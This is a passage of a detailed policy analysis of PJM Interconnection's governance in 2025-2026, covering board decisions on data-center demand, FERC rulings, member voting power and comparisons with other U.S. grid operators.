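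The board did not follow the ranking of the November votes. It took the connect-and-manage approach from the packages of the consumer advocates and the legislators, which had scored 1.123 and 1.012. It also directed PJM to develop an emergency purchase of new capacity, drawing on ideas from a coalition that included Constellation, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The joint proposal Constellation presented had scored only 0.836.

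Two parts of the plan moved quickly. One was the price collar, a cap and floor on capacity prices that had applied to the two auctions of 2025. In January the board only asked members for their views on extending it, but on 12 February it announced that it would extend the collar. The political pressure is easier to see here, because PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) cites the support of the White House and the governors. FERC accepted the extension in April (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026).

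The other was the faster connection route, which PJM filed on 27 February and FERC approved on 9 June. PJM may consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from projects of at least 250 megawatts that can start within three years, according to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026). The first provisions took effect on 10 June and the rest on 31 July, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Both measures were Tariff changes, so PJM could file them without the members' approval.

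### A second vote, and a second decision

The emergency purchase took longer. The Tariff already allowed PJM to buy capacity outside the normal auction, but only after three auctions in a row had fallen short. The board wanted to act sooner, and it needed rules on how much to buy, for how long and who would pay.

In March the Markets and Reliability Committee voted 68 to 1, a score of 4.909, to start work on the related connect-and-manage rules, according to PJM (2026). A second fast path, covering both those rules and the emergency purchase, ran from 8 April to 30 June. Members then endorsed one of thirteen proposals related to the emergency purchase, according to Advanced Energy United. They did not endorse PJM's own proposal, which scored 1.496. All 17 end-use customers who voted opposed it, as did 15 of 17 distributors and 7 of 10 transmission owners, according to PJM.

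The proposal that won the members' vote came from a coalition of members, relied on voluntary subscriptions and received more than two-thirds of the sector-weighted vote. The board rejected it on 27 July. In PJM's second *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board acknowledged the vote but concluded that a voluntary scheme gave too little assurance that anyone would buy enough capacity to fill the gap. It told PJM to file a proposal for a mandatory purchase instead. The companies that supply retail customers would pay, unless a state directed otherwise. A utility could opt out only with support from its governor's office, its state regulator and the customer involved.

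The board also made connect and manage stricter. Utilities would have to set up a service, now called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, under which new large customers without their own capacity would have their power cut first and be compensated. It reversed itself on the capacity market, though both decisions aimed to protect other customers from higher costs. In January it had kept these customers in the auction's demand, arguing that removing them would shift costs to everyone else. In July it removed new ones until they brought their own supply, so that they would not raise prices for existing customers.

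### FERC's rulings

While PJM debated, FERC was making its own decisions on large customers. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's Tariff unjust and unreasonable because the Tariff was unclear about data centers sited beside power plants, and ordered PJM to offer those data centers several kinds of transmission service. On 23 March 2026 it denied the market monitor's complaint, holding that the monitor had not met the burden of proof under Section 206. RTO Insider quotes FERC as acknowledging, however, that the complaint raised "very important issues".

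On 29 September FERC accepted the emergency purchase proposed in the July filings but suspended it for five months. It opened a written hearing on how to divide the costs, the terms on which transmission owners could leave, and the collateral suppliers had to post. It also encouraged PJM to file a new version, according to Troutman Energy Report. PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day but postponed the auction, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

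In October FERC rejected most of the plan for cutting off large customers. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC did so because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. FERC kept two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), a gas industry report.

By one estimate, the shortage behind the case for urgency then shrank by about nine-tenths in roughly three months. PJM's initial target for the emergency purchase was 6,800 megawatts, based on the shortfall in the latest auction. By early November, after utilities had lowered their forecasts of large new customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

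PJM filed another set of rules on 16 November in response to FERC's (2026) order of 18 June to justify its treatment of large customers or change it. The Energy Department had asked FERC to address the subject the previous October, as the law firm White & Case explains. PJM's main proposal, called Fast Energization, would study new power plants and new large customers together and cut the interconnection process from two years to one. It would also require money and proof of readiness earlier, to drive out speculative projects, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). A second filing would require data centers to stay connected through routine disturbances, after 3.9 gigawatts of them switched to their own generators at once on 22 July.

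Some large buyers of power dislike the main proposal. Miller (2026), writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in the opinion piece *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the proposal will slow the connection of both power plants and customers.

### How long it took

How long PJM took to respond depends on which warning we count from. The faster connection route came into force about 39 months after PJM's study of February 2023. That overstates the delay, because the accreditation rules that FERC accepted in January 2024 were also a response to that study. Data centers became the main worry later, so the board's letter of 8 August 2025 is a better starting point.

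| Stage | Faster connection of plants | Emergency purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Before the members' process began | none | 82 days |
| Members' process, up to the vote | 103 days | 83 days |
| Board's decision | 58 days | 27 days |
| Filing and FERC's review | 145 days | 64 days |
| Total | 306 days | 256 days |
| Result | First provisions in force 10 June 2026 | Suspended 29 September 2026 |

The first column starts with the opening of the fast path, and the second starts with the board's order of 16 January. Members used about a third of the time in each case. FERC's review of the faster connection route took as long as the members' whole process. The route probably needed a review because it changed who gets to connect first.

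By early December 2026, almost 16 months after the board opened the fast path, PJM had extended a price cap and let a limited number of large plants move ahead in line. It had not bought the emergency capacity or put the curtailment service into effect.

### A failed vote, or useful advice

In announcing the January decision, PJM (2026) acknowledged that members had reached no consensus on any of the twelve proposals, but said their analyses had helped the board put its package together. The votes were advisory from the start, and the board used members' ideas. On this reading, members did what the board asked, and a binding vote would have been much worse. If the votes had been binding, once all twelve proposals failed, PJM would have had to prove under Section 206 that its existing rules were unlawful before it could extend the price cap or open the faster route.

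The missed deadline is the main evidence on the other side. The board wanted to file in December so that new rules would be ready for the next auction, but the first filings came at the end of February. The rules on curtailment and emergency supply were not ready in time. It is unclear how much harm the delay did. Agreement in November might have saved some of the two months the board spent deliberating, but no rule filed that winter could have produced many new plants for a delivery year starting in 2028.

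The vote was a crude way to find out what members would accept. Members voted on each of twelve whole packages and could not rank them or vote on individual parts. The board then combined pieces of different packages without a count of which pieces had support. Outsiders could still make a fair guess. On the day of the vote, analysts at the research firm Capstone saw consensus forming around a faster connection route, better load forecasts and an extended price cap, Utility Dive reported. The route and the cap were the first parts of the plan that FERC approved. FERC delayed or rejected the parts that divided members most, which covered who pays for new supply and who loses power first.

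The June vote is harder to fit with the view that the board needed only advice. This time members agreed, by the same two-thirds standard they had missed in November, and the board overruled them. The board had a serious reason, which was that voluntary subscriptions might have left the region short. But that reason weakened when the forecast gap fell toward 630 megawatts, and FERC's first objection to the mandatory plan was about dividing costs, which matters less when buyers volunteer. FERC never ruled on the members' version and might have objected to it too. Even so, members reached agreement in 83 days in 2026, and the delay that followed came from the board's decision to file something else and from FERC's response to that filing.

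## Who controls PJM's own rules

PJM's board could overrule its members on emergency capacity in July 2026 because the rules were in the Tariff. The board has much less freedom to change the Operating Agreement, which covers voting, board elections, the energy market and transmission planning. Critics argue that established companies use their power over that agreement, along with rights they kept when they formed PJM, to protect their position.

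The dispute over who controls PJM's rules predates its independent board. Shapiro (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro in Support of Respondent*, recounts the history. In 1996, FERC rejected the utilities' first plans for PJM, one of which would have let them "exercise ultimate control over" it. In 1997, FERC approved a structure that it thought made the board independent enough of the transmission owners. From 2009 to 2011, a PJM review group discussed redistributing the filing rights but never agreed on a change, according to Altenburg.

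### What the transmission owners kept

The utilities that own the high-voltage lines in PJM let PJM operate them but kept many ownership rights. In *American Municipal Power, Inc. v. FERC* (2023), a federal appeals court explained that PJM has only the authority the owners granted it in the Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement. The owners keep every right they did not specifically transfer, including the right to file their own revenue requirements and rate design with FERC.

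Members have no vote on that agreement, so these rights lie outside the stakeholder process. The rights matter because a utility earns a return on what it builds. Owners themselves plan some local projects, called supplemental projects, and recover the cost from customers. Blumsack, citing the legal scholars Ari Peskoe and Joshua Macey, argues that this gives owners a reason to favor their own small projects over more efficient regional lines.

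Owners joined PJM voluntarily and can also leave. Blumsack argues that the threat of withdrawal makes it hard for PJM to adopt important but controversial rules. The effect is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no vote count or FERC order when PJM drops a rule to keep a utility from leaving. Blumsack cites legal scholarship to support the claim but does not list any abandoned rules.

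### Six companies and 119 votes

In PJM's lower committees and task forces, every company in a corporate group has its own vote, a practice known as affiliate voting. By July 2026 members and their affiliates had 1,054 votes at that level, and nine corporate groups held 180 of them. LS Power, which develops and owns power plants, had 26, while the 14 state consumer advocates had one each. Blumsack reports that affiliates outnumber voting members by more than two to one among generation owners and by more than three to one among transmission owners.

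That month, consumer advocates pointed to a vote in the task force on reserves, which PJM's proposal won 119 to 62, with two abstentions. The five largest groups have 116 votes between them: LS Power has 26; NRG, American Electric Power and EDP Renewables have 23 each; and BP has 21. Invenergy's 19 would bring the total to 135, so six companies could have cast all 119 yes votes. Even if all 87 members on the customer side had voted no, they would still have lost.

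PJM publishes no breakdown of the votes, so this calculation shows only who could have cast them. The six companies include wind and solar developers as well as gas plant owners, and these groups do not always benefit from the same reserve rules. The six could have voted as a bloc, but the vote total is not evidence that they did.

A proposal defeated in a lower committee can still pass in a higher one. In June 2026 a task force rejected PJM's proposal on power plants that are about to retire, by 88 votes to 60, and four corporate groups could have cast all 88 no votes. PJM took the proposal to the Markets and Reliability Committee, which weights votes by sector and passed it on 28 July. Votes that count affiliates separately are uncommon in the standing committees. The Planning Committee last held one in October 2024, and the Operating Committee held none between June 2023 and April 2026,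 but the Market Implementation Committee holds five to seven a year.

The stronger complaint is about who controls the agenda. A proposal that wins in a lower committee becomes the main motion in the committee above and is voted on before its rivals. Distributors and end-use customers can reach only 2.0 together, so they can block a rule in the Members Committee but need some suppliers' votes to reach the 2.50 required to start work on a new subject. The three supply-side sectors can reach 3.0 together, which is enough to start work on a new subject but not to pass a rule without some votes from distributors or customers.

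PJM disputes part of the complaint. In its comments after FERC's July conference, PJM (2026) points out that any member can raise an issue at least once and get time on an agenda. A committee can still decline to take it up. PJM generally supports ending affiliate voting, but thinks its members should decide the matter first.

### Removing the chair

Board members serve three-year terms. In 2025 PJM's members voted not to re-elect the chair, Mark Takahashi, and another incumbent, Terry Blackwell, according to RTO Insider. A motion to reconsider Blackwell's defeat failed (RTO Insider, *PJM Stakeholders Reaffirm Board Election Results*). In September 2025 members elected Robert Ethier and Le Xie, whose terms began immediately (PJM 2025). Two more newcomers joined the board in May 2026, so at least four of the nine voting board members had arrived within about eight months.

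The removals came the year after the board bypassed the members and went to FERC on transmission planning, so members may have been punishing it. But ballots don't record voters' reasons, and members had other grievances, including a capacity price that had risen ninefold in one auction.

Removing a board member takes wider opposition than blocking a rule. Two united sectors can stop any change to the Operating Agreement, but a board candidate needs only half of the sector total, so those two sectors cannot unseat a board member if the other three support that person. Opposition to Takahashi and Blackwell must therefore have extended beyond two united sectors. The votes are poor evidence that one group of incumbents controls the board, though they do show that PJM's members as a whole can remove board members who displease them.

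If the purpose was to make the board more obedient, it did not work. In July 2026, the board, with at least four new people on it, rejected the one emergency-capacity proposal that PJM's members had endorsed. PJM also lists a dozen Tariff filings that its board has made independently since June 2022. One, in December 2022, was meant to keep customers in one area from paying more than four times what they should have for a year's capacity. Members have the most control where the board cannot file alone.

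### The fight over transmission planning

The 2024 dispute over the planning rules involved all three sources of power: the owners' separate agreement, the members' veto and the board's freedom to file. That May, members rejected the idea of moving the rules into the Tariff, which had come from some of the transmission owners, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *PJM Transmission Owners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026).

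PJM's June complaint against its own agreement was one of three linked filings. PJM also made a Section 205 filing to put the rules in the Tariff, and the owners filed changes to their separate agreement. PJM and the owners described the changes as an inseparable package.

The package failed because of the owners' changes. One of them, to section 7.9, would have let an owner challenge any Tariff change that PJM or the owners wanted to file, if the owner believed that it conflicted with certain parts of the owners' agreement. The owner could have sent the matter to dispute resolution, delayed the filing by ten days and demanded a decision from a neutral arbiter. No other market participant would have had that right. Under the existing rules, PJM normally consults both the owners and the Members Committee at least seven days before it files a Tariff change.

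In December 2024, FERC found that eight of the owners' changes were not just and reasonable, and it rejected the entire proposal. It also ruled that PJM had not proved that the existing location of the planning rules was unreasonable. On rehearing in 2025, it upheld its findings on the eight changes but found the location question moot.

The owners appealed, and PJM supported them. American Municipal Power, which buys power for public utilities, led the members who sided with FERC. Because the package was indivisible, the owners had to overturn all eight of FERC's findings. On 5 June 2026 the court ruled against them by upholding one, that section 7.9 would have given the owners undue influence over PJM's filings. It also rejected the argument that FERC had taken away the owners' filing rights, because the owners had used those rights and FERC had reviewed what they filed.

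In this dispute the board allied itself with the most powerful incumbents and the members opposed them both, contrary to the usual charge that the members' veto protects incumbents from an independent board. According to Shapiro's brief, the region's state utility commissions sided with the members on the owners' amendments, telling FERC that the changes would limit PJM's independence and make it harder to develop cost-effective regional lines. FERC never finally decided whether the planning rules belong in the Operating Agreement, and PJM asked again in 2026 to move them, this time without the owners' amendments.

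### Capture without a consistent winner

The scholarly case for capture comes mostly from law journals. Blumsack's review for FERC relies on Shelley Welton's *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era* (2021) and Daniel Walters and Andrew Kleit's *Grid Governance in the Energy-Trilemma Era* (2022). Walters and Kleit, among others, find that the voting system adapts slowly, which makes it harder for new technologies and companies to enter. Peskoe argues more narrowly that transmission owners can exploit "stagnant" governance.

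The same review describes a "culture of 'no'" in the Members Committee, where no constituency consistently wins. Both conclusions come from members of the RTO Governance Research Network, which Blumsack directs and to which Welton, Peskoe, Walters and Kleit all belong. Blumsack cautions that the review does not represent the views of the whole network.

Both conclusions can be right because they rest on different evidence. The voting studies count ballots in one committee. They leave out supplemental projects, which owners build without a vote, and storage developers that stay away because the rules do not suit them. When a question does come to a vote, a deadlock preserves the old rules, many of which the founding companies wrote.

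The record on individual votes is mixed. End-use customers and distributors blocked the 2019 reserve pricing compromise, which a supply-side member had presented. On 19 August 2026, a proposal from a group representing residential consumers to amend the Operating Agreement failed, although every vote from consumer advocates was in favor. Much of the opposition came from generation and transmission owners (PJM 2026). On price, the evidence suggests that each side can block the other, not that one side has captured PJM. The case for capture is stronger in transmission, where the owners hold rights that members cannot change by vote. The evidence here that they build the wrong lines as a result is indirect, because it comes through Blumsack's summary.

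The voting studies also cannot show how members behave when their shared interests conflict with those of outsiders. Generators and distributors disagree about capacity prices, but both stand to lose if the board or the states gain power at the members' expense. FERC asked them about such a shift in 2026.

### FERC's deadline

At PJM's annual meeting in May 2026, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, announced a conference on PJM's governance. In a speech that FERC published, she told the members she had "great appetite for aggression when the country's future hangs in the balance". All five commissioners attended the conference on 23 July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

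Swett said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and gave stakeholders until the end of September to agree, at least in principle, on credible reforms. Otherwise, Swett warned, FERC was "not going to hesitate to use the full extent of our legal authority" (quoted in Altenburg). Howland (2026) reported in *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* that there seemed to be broad support at the conference for a more independent board, possibly with advisory votes, and for giving the states more influence.

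A week later FERC asked the participants twenty questions, and on 10 August it issued a notice starting mediated talks. It told PJM to draft reforms for them. In the meantime PJM surveyed its voting members, and 52 companies answered, about a tenth of those eligible. They agreed on only a few points, such as the length of board terms and the use of proxies, and many chose "maybe". PJM took this as a sign that there was room to negotiate.

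### PJM's eight terms

PJM presented its proposals to members on 19 August and filed them with FERC two days later:

| Subject | Existing rule | PJM's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Energy market and transmission planning | Changes under Section 205 need members' approval | Rules sit only in the Tariff, and PJM can file changes alone |
| Members' votes | Binding on the Operating Agreement | Advisory on the grid operator's functions, with two new fast processes |
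| Committees | Two senior committees; affiliates vote in the lower ones | Abolish the Markets and Reliability Committee; lower committees vote as the Members Committee does |
| Board terms | Three years | Nine years, with no renomination |
| Board decisions | Published in minutes and letters | Explore open sessions where each board member speaks and votes |
| State proposals on resource adequacy | States have no filing rights | PJM files a state proposal if it meets several conditions |
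| The states' organization | Represents utility commissions | Adds governors' representatives; can put proposals forward on equal terms |
| Board nominating committee | Five sector representatives and three board members | Adds state appointees |

Resource adequacy means having enough generating capacity to meet demand. The states already hold some filing rights over it in other regions.

The first two provisions would remove the members' veto over the energy market and transmission planning. Members would keep their power over the voting process and board elections, which would stay in the Operating Agreement. Nine-year terms would weaken the threat of removal, since a board member who cannot run again does not risk losing re-election. The board and the Members Committee would evaluate each board member every three years.

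PJM's offer to the states had tighter limits. Before PJM would file a state proposal, members would have to approve an issue charge on the subject, a supermajority of the Organization of PJM States would have to support the proposal, and a majority in the Members Committee would have to approve it. The board could also refuse to file it for safety or reliability reasons. Unanimous support from both customer sectors would provide 2.0 of the 2.5 needed for a majority in the committee, so a state proposal would also need votes from supply-side companies.

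PJM's Operating Agreement bars anyone who has been a director, officer or employee of a member company within the past two years from joining the board. FERC asked whether to shorten the period to one year. PJM said it would support dropping the requirement altogether to widen the pool of candidates, which fits poorly with the aim of independence. It would rely instead on its code of conduct and its rules on financial interests.

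### The vote of 30 September

The Members Committee met on the day of the deadline to vote on three term sheets, one from PJM, one from the consumer advocates and one from a group of members. Only the members' version passed, according to Altenburg. PJM told FERC the same day that the Organization of PJM States, the governors' collaborative and other state representatives did not consider that version satisfactory.

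State officials objected in particular that the members' version would give members new filing rights over resource adequacy, let them control how states took part in resource adequacy decisions, and create a steering committee under members' control. In *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*, Power Play NJ (2026), a newsletter that campaigns for consumers, described the members' proposal as a weaker version of the other two. The proposal gave states somewhat more of a voice but let companies block the proposals that states wanted to send to FERC.

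PJM's version, at least as it stood in August, also gave members a check on the states. In their own version, members went further and sought new power over rules that the board could already file alone. The board's power to file capacity market changes had kept the deadlocks of 2011 and 2023 short, so giving members new rights over those changes could bring back the risk of long deadlocks.

Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania state representative who spoke for a bipartisan group of legislators, accused members of "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue". Her group had its own stake in the outcome, because PJM had declined to give state legislators a formal role, arguing that they cannot act on behalf of a state.

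Members could answer that they had reached an agreement by the end of September, as Swett had asked. They could also argue that checking the board is not always obstruction, since the board overruled them on the emergency purchase and FERC then suspended the board's plan.

Still, this vote fits the charge of incumbent capture better than any other at PJM. In November 2025 members had rejected twelve proposals on data centers. Ten months later, when the question was their own power, enough of them agreed in time to meet the deadline. The consumer advocates, who also vote, lost. This was one vote, held under threat from a regulator, and the sponsors may have asked for more than they expected to get as a negotiating position. But it shows members favoring their collective power over a reform designed to reduce it, and counting wins between suppliers and customers would miss that.

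### FERC since the deadline

FERC does not appear to have carried out its threat. As of 11 November, the last entry in its published timeline of the case was the 10 August notice (FERC, 2026). Consumer groups were pressing for action that month (Consumers for Better Grid, *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM*, 2026).

Part of the difficulty is legal, because FERC's power to change PJM's governance is disputed. Peskoe (2026) argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* that FERC's authority over transmission governance allows it to reallocate filing rights and change the nominating committee. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in its *Statement on FERC technical conference regarding PJM’s governance* that precedent limits FERC's power to dictate many specific reforms, and that PJM, its members and the states should settle the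 matter themselves. PJM has proposed putting state appointees on the nominating committee, but it cautiously reads precedent to suggest that its members should approve the change.

FERC may be able to change the members' veto more easily than the transmission owners' filing rights. The June 2026 judgment repeated the *Atlantic City* rule that protects utilities' own filing rights, so the transmission owners' rights look safe from a FERC order. The members' veto comes from a contract that FERC accepted, and FERC can change a contract's terms under Section 206 if it proves them unjust or unreasonable. In the 2024 planning case, FERC ruled that PJM had not proved this, but on rehearing it set the question aside as moot, so it could take the question up again without overturning a final ruling of its own.

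## New York, New England and the operators where votes only advise

In 2026 FERC asked whether PJM could learn from the other grid operators. Five others answer to FERC under the same law, and four of them hold stakeholder votes, so they offer a test of whether PJM's deadlocks come from voting itself or from PJM's version of it. James, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *How the RTO Stakeholder Process Affects Market Efficiency*, compared all six for the R Street Institute, using interviews and market monitors' reports. The operators differ in how they count votes and in what follows when a vote fails:

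| Operator | States covered | Sectors | Share needed | After a failed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 13 and Washington, D.C. | Five, equal weight | 66.7% | Operating Agreement stays as it is; board can still change most of the Tariff |
| New York (NYISO) | 1 | Five, 17 to 21.5% each | 58% | No ordinary filing; emergency rules last 120 days |
| New England (ISO-NE) | 6 | Six, equal weight | 60% for market rules, 66⅔% for other rules | Operator can file anyway |
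| Midcontinent (MISO) | 15 | Ten, 4 to 16% each | Majority | Operator can file anyway |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | 14 | Two, averaged | 66% | Board decides |
| California (CAISO) | 1 and a small part of Nevada | No vote | None | Does not arise |

### New York: the board and the members must agree

NYISO's *Independent System Operator Agreement* (2007) gives generation owners and other suppliers 21.5 percent of the vote each, transmission owners and end-use customers 20 percent each, and a sector for public power and environmental groups 17 percent. Under the *ISO Agreement*, a motion needs 58 percent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. The 2007 text divides the end-use and public power sectors into smaller groups with fixed shares. Environmental groups hold 2 percent of the total vote, and one statewide consumer advocate, chosen by the board, holds 2.7 percent. PJM's formula reserves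 no share for either.

New York's sector weights slightly favor suppliers. If generation owners and other suppliers all vote no, a motion can reach only 57 percent and fails. No other pair of sectors can block a motion alone, whereas at PJM any two united sectors can. End-use customers and the public power sector together hold 37 percent, so to block a motion they would need additional votes, such as those of more than a quarter of the transmission owners.

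James and colleagues explain that NYISO can make a Section 205 filing only if its board and the members' Management Committee both agree. In an emergency the board can file alone, but the new rule expires after 120 days unless the committee concurs. Either side can also take the harder Section 206 route. Formally, New York's members have a wider veto than PJM's because theirs also covers the tariffs, which contain the capacity market rules.

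### New England and the jump ball

New England's members vote through the New England Power Pool (NEPOOL), but ISO New England's *Participants Agreement* (2015) makes their votes advisory. The six sectors are generation, transmission, suppliers, public power, end users and "alternative resources", which covers renewable power, small local generators and firms that help customers cut demand. Each has a sixth of the vote once the alternative resources sector has enough members to fill its share. Two sectors voting together cannot defeat a market rule without more than 40 percent of a third sector's vote.

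In New England, market rules need 60 percent of the vote, the lowest threshold. Operating procedures, reliability standards and most other tariff terms need 66⅔ percent, and a slate of board candidates needs 70 percent. If members reject two slates in a row, the nominating committee picks one of the two and the board makes the final choice. PJM's members removed a board chair on their own in 2025, which New England's members could not do.

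Members cannot stop a proposal by stalling, either. Each committee must vote within a set period of up to 35 days, and if a technical committee misses its deadline, the proposal moves on without its advice. Once the top committee has voted or missed its deadline, the operator can file its own proposal whatever the result.

The members' leverage comes from a provision known in the industry as the "jump ball". If a market rule that differs from the operator's wins at least 60 percent of the vote, the operator must include it in its FERC filing, describe it in detail and explain why it prefers its own. FERC can then adopt all or part of either version, whichever it finds "just and reasonable and preferable". FERC has no such choice in an ordinary Section 205 case, and in a jump ball nobody has to prove that the existing rule is unlawful.

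One such contest reached FERC in April 2020. After a dispute about keeping two generating units, Mystic 8 and 9, available, FERC had issued an order on fuel security, and the operator responded with a new market design. *NEPOOL Supports Alternate Market design* (Cavanaugh, 2020) reports that the operator's design won 39.59 percent of the members' vote and the members' amended version won 61.70 percent. Both would have failed under PJM's threshold. The filing, including the members' alternative, ran to more than 1,700 pages, according to Utility Dive's *New England grid operator, market participants divided*. The process gave FERC a choice within weeks, but FERC accepted neither design.

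The operator and its members often have a reason to settle before going to FERC, since the operator can file without the members and the members can submit a rival proposal. On 30 December 2025, the operator and NEPOOL jointly filed a plan to replace New England's three-year-ahead capacity auction with one held much closer to the year it covers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *ISO-NE Seeks to Establish a Prompt Capacity Market and Deactivation Framework* (2026). PJM's members have repeatedly failed to agree on capacity rules, but one joint filing in New England does not show that the members' right to submit a rival proposal, known as the jump ball, made the difference.

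### Where the board has the last word

MISO runs the grid in parts of 15 states in the Midwest and the South. Its Advisory Committee has 25 seats, and state regulators hold four of them, more than any other sector. A majority can pass a motion if members had proper notice, but the motion is only a recommendation. MISO can file a proposal that the committee rejected and only has to report the filing.

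The states also act through a separate body, the Organization of MISO States. In 2013 it gained filing rights over how MISO divides the cost of transmission lines, as part of the agreement that brought the utility Entergy into MISO. If 66 percent of its voting members agree, it can ask MISO to make a filing. MISO may refuse but must explain why.

SPP, which covers 14 central states, sorts its members into those that own transmission lines and those that use them. A proposal passes if the average of the two groups' approval rates is at least 66 percent. Blumsack recommends this system as an option for PJM because one sector cannot defeat a proposal alone if the other supports it enough. This is true only when the opposing sector is divided. Even if every transmission user votes yes, the proposal still needs 32 percent of the owners, so a united sector can vote down any proposal, which no single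 sector can do at PJM. However, a proposal that fails at SPP goes to a board that can approve, reject or revise the committee's decision.

SPP's states have the strongest formal role of any described here. SPP's Regional State Committee, with members from each state, can make Section 205 filings on how to divide costs and on resource adequacy, according to James and colleagues. In August 2026, PJM proposed a much weaker role for its states.

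California's operator has no member committees and no votes. The operator or a stakeholder starts the process with an issue paper, the operator ranks possible projects each year with stakeholders' input, and anyone can comment on the drafts. The governor appoints all five members of the board, subject to the state senate's approval. This board replaced one made up of stakeholders. In 2016 the operator drafted a plan for a multistate board so that it could expand across the West, but the plan stalled that summer.

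### Contentious votes without PJM's stalemates

Blumsack concludes from the research that voting in New York and New England can be contentious but has not led to stalemates like PJM's. Recent New York votes fit that description. In June 2025 the Management Committee passed two motions unanimously, and it later approved a ten-year reliability plan despite concerns from stakeholders and the market monitor about the planning method, according to RTO Insider's *NYISO Management Committee*.

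Still, the finding rests mostly on a lack of reports. Most of the voting studies Blumsack cites are about PJM, and "stalemate" means different things at different operators. PJM's failed votes of 2011, 2023 and 2025 were all advisory. If MISO's committee rejected every option on a list, MISO would file anyway and few people would call it a deadlock. PJM's dispute over reserves, where the board cannot file alone, is the better comparison with New York.

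James and colleagues studied market results by reviewing about four years of market monitors' reports and interviewing market participants, state commissioners and board members. They found no compelling evidence that the two operators with shared control, New York and PJM, had less efficient market designs than the operators whose boards decide. Interviewees often said those two had the most sophisticated markets, and some saw the members' vote as a useful check on an operator's staff, who may pursue their own goals.

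That counts against the idea that binding votes always produce worse rules, but it is not strong evidence. Many of the interviewees took part in the process they were judging, and the paper acknowledges that there is little data on overall market efficiency. It also misstates PJM's threshold as 75 percent. Most importantly, it came out in 2017, before the data center growth and capacity shortages that have since tested PJM.

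### Slow without a members' veto

Advisory systems also have delays. In 2015, MISO's market monitor made 22 recommendations, and 14 of them repeated earlier reports, even though members could not have blocked any of them from reaching FERC. The monitor was not surprised by the pace, because many of the changes needed new tariff language and software that take years. James and colleagues found repeated recommendations at every operator, and considered them weak evidence of bad governance because many eventually led to action.

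New England had a similar delay, but its threshold is 60 percent and its board can file alone, so a members' veto was not the cause. For years the operator met part of its need for fast reserves by ordering extra plants to run, outside the day-ahead market. This lowered prices and weakened the incentive to build flexible plants, according to *EMM Comments on DASI Filing* (2023) by Potomac Economics, the region's outside market monitor. The monitor had "long recommended" buying those reserves in the day-ahead market, but the proposal reached FERC only in late 2023.

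Public interest groups have also complained that New England's process is one-sided. Acadia Center's *Comments from PIOs on New England ISO Governance Reform* (2021) asked the states to press for fewer barriers to participation, both at the operator and at NEPOOL. The groups are an interested party, but they were asking for access, which a lower threshold does not provide.

Kiesling (2026), in *The promise and perils of exclusion*, explains why access matters so much by treating a grid operator as a club, an organization that shares a crowded resource among members who accept its rules. In the standard economic theory of clubs, people who are shut out can start another club, and that threat restrains the first. Nobody can build a second transmission grid, so companies that the rules exclude have no alternative.

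The rules that exclude them are often technical, covering financial collateral, the data a plant must send to the operator, and how much capacity it may sell. PJM, for example, requires some participants to post collateral unless they have a net worth of at least $500,000 to $1 million or assets of $5 million to $10 million. Such rules protect the grid from members who fail to deliver, but many date from the 1990s and suit large gas plants better than batteries or groups of small generators. Kiesling argues that supermajority votes followed by FERC review make these rules slow to change.

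Kiesling notes long backlogs of projects waiting to connect at PJM, MISO and California's operator, though only PJM of the three gives members a binding vote. As Kiesling summarizes it, *Participatory democracy in dynamic contexts* (2022), Lenhart and Fox's review of all the American operators, including Texas, found that participation rules designed around older technologies fit newer companies poorly. Kiesling's institutional analysis does not measure whether stricter rules kept companies out, but it suggests that changing the voting formula alone would leave much of the problem in place.

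### Five explanations, two close comparisons

Blumsack suggests that lower thresholds may partly explain why New York and New England avoid stalemates. PJM's past votes allow a rough test. The price-cutting Package 13 would have passed in 2011 with a threshold of 58 or 60 percent. The most popular option in 2023 received 56 percent of the maximum score, and the most popular data center package in 2025 received 47 percent, so both would still have failed. A lower threshold settles close votes, but it does little when members are split several ways.

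Shared filing rights are another possible explanation, since PJM is nearly alone in not sharing them over any of its governing documents. Sharing may help by forcing the board and members to bargain, since neither can get a rule without the other's agreement. It cannot help simply by limiting vetoes, because New York's members can block more than PJM's can. PJM's capacity votes fit the bargaining explanation, because the board did not need the members' agreement. PJM's reserve rules do not fit it, because the board does need their agreement on those, and years of talks have not produced a deal.

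The number of members probably matters less. New England had 450 participants in 2017, not far below PJM's 520 or so eligible voters, most of whom do not take part. The effect of the number of states is harder to judge. MISO and SPP cover as many states as PJM, but their members' votes are advisory, so their experience is not evidence of whether a binding vote works across that many states. PJM is also the only multistate operator that gives states no formal authority, according to Blumsack.

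The operators also face different problems. SPP's utilities, and many of MISO's, still own power plants as well as the lines and the retail business, so the same company is on both sides of the capacity price dispute that divides PJM. New York and New England are more like PJM, because they have capacity markets and their local utilities mostly don't own power plants. But neither has anything like northern Virginia's concentration of data centers.

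That leaves two close comparisons to test five explanations. PJM differs from both in its voting threshold, filing rights, number of states and demand growth, and any of these could account for its stalemates. An operator that changed one rule and kept the others would provide much better evidence. PJM may change its rules soon, but it has proposed changing many at once.

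## Crises that ended stakeholder boards in California and Texas

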